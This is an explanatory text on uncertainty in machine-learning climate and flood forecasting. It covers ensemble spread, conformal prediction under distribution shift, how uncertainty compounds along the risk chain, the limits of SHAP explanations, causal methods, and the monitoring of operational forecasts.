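If each member of an ensemble also estimates the noise in its own prediction, the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated. *Overcoming "Physics Shock" in Earth Observation* (2026) does this for flood maps with a standard formula:

total variance = average of the members' own variances + variance of their predictions

If three models predict river flows of 100, 110 and 120 cubic metres per second, each with an estimated noise standard deviation of 10, the aleatory variance is 10² = 100. The epistemic variance is the average squared distance from the mean prediction, (100 + 0 + 100) / 3 ≈ 67. The total variance is about 167, or a standard deviation of about 13. If all three models had predicted 110, the epistemic variance would have been zero, even if the actual flow was 300.

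Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, measured this kind of false agreement. They trained ten LSTMs on the same data from 269 undammed river basins in western Canada, using different random starting points, as is standard practice. They then compared the typical error with the spread of the ten predictions for 2013 to 2022. The error was about twice the spread at ordinary flows, about ten times the spread for flows in the top 1% of the 1980–2005 training record, and 18 times the spread for flows above the highest in that record.

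The figure of 18 overstates the problem a forecaster would face, partly because the spread leaves out measurement noise and gauges are least accurate in the biggest floods. Sorting days by their actual flow also picks out days when the models predicted too little flow. When Gallant and Wilson sorted by predicted flow, which is all a forecaster has, the ratio rose from 2.1 for the lowest flows to 4.3 for the highest. Multiplying every range by a constant wouldn't fix this, because the error grew by a factor of about 2.5 when the spread doubled.

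Days with a wide spread tended to have large errors, but ranking days by predicted flow identified the large errors almost as well as ranking them by spread. A forecaster would therefore learn little more from the spread than that big floods are harder to predict.

An ensemble also shows only the uncertainties its builders chose to vary. *Flood forecasting using a physics-guided conditional denoising diffusion probabilistic model* (2026) generates 20 possible versions of a flood from the same inputs. The inputs use measured rainfall, so the versions leave out the uncertainty of a rainfall forecast, which a real warning would have to include. The paper also treats ground roughness as known and uses only three scenarios for how wet the ground was beforehand. It lists these omissions, but an emergency manager who saw only the 20 maps could easily mistake them for the full range of outcomes.

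### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal prediction works with any model. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes the basic version:

1. Hold back some past cases from training.
2. Train the model on the rest and predict the held-back cases.
3. Sort the sizes of the errors on those cases.
4. Add and subtract the error at the right rank from each new prediction.

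With 99 held-back days and a 90% target, the method uses the 90th smallest error as the margin on each side of a new forecast. If that error is 3 °C, a forecast of 31 °C becomes a range of 28 to 34 °C. The method guarantees at least 90% coverage on average, even for a poor model, provided that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their statistics.

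A changing climate breaks that condition. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that coverage falls when more of the new cases come from a group that is harder to predict. Suppose a model's ranges contain the true value on 94% of ordinary days and 54% of stormy ones. If 10% of days are stormy, overall coverage is 0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 54% = 90%, which meets the target. If 30% of days become stormy, it drops to 82%, although coverage on each type of day is unchanged. Even before the change, the 90% figure was no use to anyone who needed the ranges mainly for storms.

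In *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting*, Mariya (2026) found similar differences between places and days in real forecasts. The study used a coarse global grid and a small neural network, calibrating temperature ranges on 2017 and 2018 and testing them on the next three years. With one margin for the whole world, five-day forecasts had 94% coverage overall but only about 70% in large areas outside the tropics. Using a separate margin for each grid cell brought overall coverage to 89% and made it more even across most of the map.

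The misses were still clustered. On one day in twenty, the 90% ranges covered 86% of the globe or less. After a miss, the same cell had a 39% chance of another miss the next day, compared with 11% when Mariya shuffled the days. For a farmer or a hospital, a week of consecutive misses is much worse than the same number scattered over a year. The more elaborate method gained little here, because a simple margin based on a normal distribution had practically the same interval score.

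Harris and Sriver (2024), in *Quantifying uncertainty in climate projections with conformal ensembles*, extend conformal prediction to climate projections. They train a model to predict observations from a set of climate models, then use its errors in past years to set the width of the uncertainty range. This requires the relationship between the climate models and reality to stay roughly the same until 2099. To test this, they treated each climate model in turn as the real world, and their ranges did better than the usual spread between models. But the test can't detect a mistake that all the climate models share.

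*Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies conformal prediction to weather forecasts and assumes that the climate does not change significantly between the calibration and prediction years. This assumption is much safer over a few years than over longer periods.

### Uncertainty along the risk chain

A good range for the hazard is only one part of the uncertainty in the risk. Suppose hazard, exposure and vulnerability are each uncertain by a factor of 2, meaning that the true value probably lies between half and double the estimate. Because risk is their product, the errors add up on a logarithmic scale. If they are independent, their squares add:

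combined factor = exp(√(3 × (ln 2)²)) = 2^√3 ≈ 3.3

An expected loss estimated at 100,000 dollars a year could then be anywhere from about 30,000 to 330,000 dollars, a factor of 3.3 either way. If all three errors went in the same direction, the factor would be 8. A perfect hazard model would reduce the factor of 3.3 only to 2.7, so a team that spends its whole budget on better flood prediction may hardly narrow the range for the loss.

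Ferrario and colleagues found no study that carried uncertainty from the input data through to a final estimate of multi-hazard risk. Researchers deal with noise in the data and uncertainty about the model at separate stages, but seldom connect the two. Even for single hazards, the reviewers describe such attempts as rare, and they single out two that use CLIMADA, an open-source platform for calculating climate risk.

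In *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis for probabilistic weather and climate-risk modelling* (2022), Kropf, Ciullo and colleagues re-examined an earlier estimate that storm surges affect 1.94 million people a year in Vietnam. They varied four inputs at once: the total population, where people live, which storms occur, and the water depth at which a person counts as affected. They tried depths from 0.5 to 3 metres, where the original study had used 1 metre. Over 10,240 combinations, the average was 1.42 million people a year, with a standard deviation of 1.03 million.

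The depth threshold accounted for about 95% of the variation. Part of this uncertainty comes from the choice of what counts as "affected", so better storm modelling won't remove it. The results also fell into two clusters, which an average and a standard deviation would have hidden. The researchers traced the gap between the clusters to an unexplained jump in the surge data at about 1.85 metres, which could be a real feature of the coast or an error in the surge model.

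Kropf and colleagues then compared mangroves, sea dykes and gabions (wire cages filled with rock) as protection up to 2050. Sea dykes were the most cost-efficient option in the original study, but they could be the least cost-efficient once the uncertainties were included. The researchers chose plausible uncertainty ranges for illustration and warn that different ranges could change the results substantially.

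*Quantifying uncertainty and sensitivity in climate risk assessments* (Dawkins, Bernie and colleagues, 2023) used the same platform to study how heat reduces the capacity for outdoor physical work in the UK. The choice between 2 °C and 4 °C of global warming affected the estimated risk more than any other input, particularly in the south. All the climate datasets that had not been adjusted to match observations underestimated the risk in the recent past. Neither CLIMADA study covers interactions between hazards.

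The best decision can stay the same even when the risk is highly uncertain, as *From risk to action* (Babich Morrow, Dawkins and colleagues) found for an idealised choice of heat protection for UK outdoor workers. In the flood-barrier example, if the estimated chance of a flood is 15% to 50%, the town should put up the barriers whichever value in that range is right. A range of 8% to 12% is much narrower but leaves the decision open. It is therefore worth checking which uncertainties could change the decision before spending money to reduce them.

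### What feature importance and SHAP values show

Feature importance measures how much a model relies on each predictor. A common method is to shuffle the values of one predictor, such as rainfall, and measure how much accuracy the model loses. SHAP values instead explain a single prediction. They use a rule from game theory to split the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction into a contribution from each predictor.

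Suppose a model's average flood probability is 10%, and it predicts 50% for one place. Using only the place's rainfall, the model would predict 30%, and using only its slope, 20%. Adding rainfall first raises the probability by 20 points, and adding it after slope raises it by 30, so rainfall's SHAP value is the average, 25 points. Slope adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes after rainfall, so its SHAP value is 15 points. The two values add up to the 40-point difference between the place's probability and the model's average.

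These values become ambiguous when predictors are correlated. Heat and ozone pollution, for example, often rise together. Suppose they are scaled so that their values are always equal, and both are 5 units above average on one day. The three models in the table then make identical predictions on every day in the record.

| Model for extra deaths | SHAP value for heat | SHAP value for ozone | Prediction |
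|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × heat | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| heat + ozone | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 × heat − ozone | 15 | −5 | 10 |

A health agency could conclude from these models that ozone is harmless, that it is as deadly as heat, or that it saves lives. No accuracy test on this record could show which model is right, because that would require data from hot days with little ozone. The table uses the version of SHAP that varies each predictor independently. Another common version accounts for the correlation between ozone and heat, and it would give 5 to each in all three models, including the one that doesn't use ozone. Shuffling has a related problem because it creates combinations that never occur, such as a heatwave with midwinter ozone levels.

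Explanations are most useful for finding faults in a model. When sunlight three months before sowing ranked among the top predictors of maize yield, this suggested that the model had learned to recognise places and years. If distance from a road dominates a landslide map, the model may have learned where people report landslides. The next step in either case is to retrain the model without the suspicious predictor and test it on new areas or years. A plausible explanation is less informative, because a model can rely on sensible predictors and still get the size of their effects wrong.

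Explanations can also suggest hypotheses. Ferrario and colleagues describe how Jiang and colleagues (2022) used LSTMs to separate the roles of snowmelt and rain in European river floods and found that rain had become more important over the decades. According to the review, most uses of these methods are still demonstrations, and few are part of a working warning system.

### Why an explanation is not a cause

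A SHAP value describes how a model uses a predictor, not what would happen if someone changed that predictor in the real world. Suppose researchers compare yearly flood damage in 200 towns, half of which have installed pumps.

| | Towns with pumps | Towns without pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Flood-prone | 80 towns, $6 million each | 20 towns, $8 million each |
| Other | 20 towns, $1 million each | 80 towns, $2 million each |
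| Average | $5.0 million | $3.2 million |

Pumps reduce damage in both flood-prone towns and other towns, but flood-prone towns are more likely to buy them. A model whose only input is whether a town has pumps will therefore predict more damage where there are pumps. Its SHAP values will accurately reflect that prediction, making pumps appear harmful.

Causal methods try to remove this kind of distortion. The researcher draws a diagram of what influences what, identifies the common causes (here, how flood-prone a town is), and compares only towns that are alike in those respects. In this example, the comparison shows that pumps save 2 million dollars a year in flood-prone towns and 1 million in the others, which is what a planner needs to know. A link that reflects a real cause is also more likely than a coincidental one to hold when the climate changes.

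The method works only if the diagram is right. If towns with pumps also have better building codes, and nobody recorded the codes, the estimated effect of the pumps will include some of the effect of the codes.

Methods that infer the diagram from data need further assumptions. The Somali displacement study that Ferrario and colleagues review used Granger causality, which tests whether past values of one series help predict another. It performed poorly because there were many variables and each was strongly related to its own past. Another method worked better, but it assumes that no variable affects another within the same time step. With monthly data, it would miss families who fled within days of an attack. Such results are a good reason to investigate a possible cause, but they are not enough on their own to decide where aid should go.

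### What to ask for before using a model

Tiggeloven and colleagues call for guardrails on artificial intelligence in early warning, including human oversight and a do-no-harm principle. They also describe a United Nations initiative on resilience to natural hazards, led by five agencies including the World Meteorological Organization and the International Telecommunication Union. The initiative builds on technical guidance for data collection, modelling and communication, and presents machine learning as a complement to physical models. Ferrario and colleagues ask for stricter validation and a clear account of the conditions in which a model can be expected to work.

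People who did not build the model should test it on places and years left out of its training. Outside testers may score a model more strictly than its builders did, as happened with Google's flood model.

The model should also be compared with the agency's current method, which may be a simple threshold on a river gauge. Half of all countries have no early-warning coverage, according to Tiggeloven and colleagues, so in many places the realistic alternative is no warning. A mediocre model could still save lives there, as long as someone measures how often it raises false alarms.

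Human oversight works only if the person in charge has grounds for overruling the model. Ferrario and colleagues write that people who use these models in emergencies need a justification they can question. Kropf and colleagues consider raw uncertainty results too technical to hand to most decision-makers. They recommend that modellers discuss the results in person, along with the value judgements that no uncertainty range includes, such as how much weight to give to future losses. An overseer also needs a warning when conditions fall outside the training data, because an ensemble may not reveal this.

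### Monitoring an operational forecast

Testing has to continue after a system enters service because upgrades can cause problems. For example, Mariya added conformal ranges to temperature forecasts from HRES, ECMWF's physical forecasting system, calibrated the ranges on data from 2017 and 2018, and checked them over the next three years. ECMWF upgraded HRES four times during those three years.

The 90% ranges for six-hour HRES forecasts covered 88.6% of the reference values in 2019, 87.9% in 2020 and 86.4% in 2021. Coverage for the small neural network, which nobody changed, stayed between 89.2% and 90.0% over the same years at every lead time. This suggests that the drop came from changes in HRES rather than the weather, though Mariya did not test each upgrade separately. The upgrades did not necessarily make HRES worse, because the reference was ERA5, which uses an older version of ECMWF's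 model, and an improved forecast could move away from it. For HRES forecasts five to seven days ahead, coverage was slightly above 90%.

Adjusting the uncertainty margin after each forecast, based on whether the outcome fell within it, improved the interval score by about 7% for forecasts up to a day ahead but changed it little at longer lead times. Each adjustment has to wait until the outcome is known, which takes ten days for a ten-day forecast.

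This kind of monitoring requires frequent outcomes. If the true coverage of a 90% range fell to 80%, 100 independent forecasts would contain about 20 misses instead of 10, which is enough to notice. Daily temperature forecasts provide 100 outcomes in a little over three months, though the check takes longer if misses come in runs. Floods in any one town are far too rare for this, so an agency has to pool results from many rivers to check its flood probabilities.
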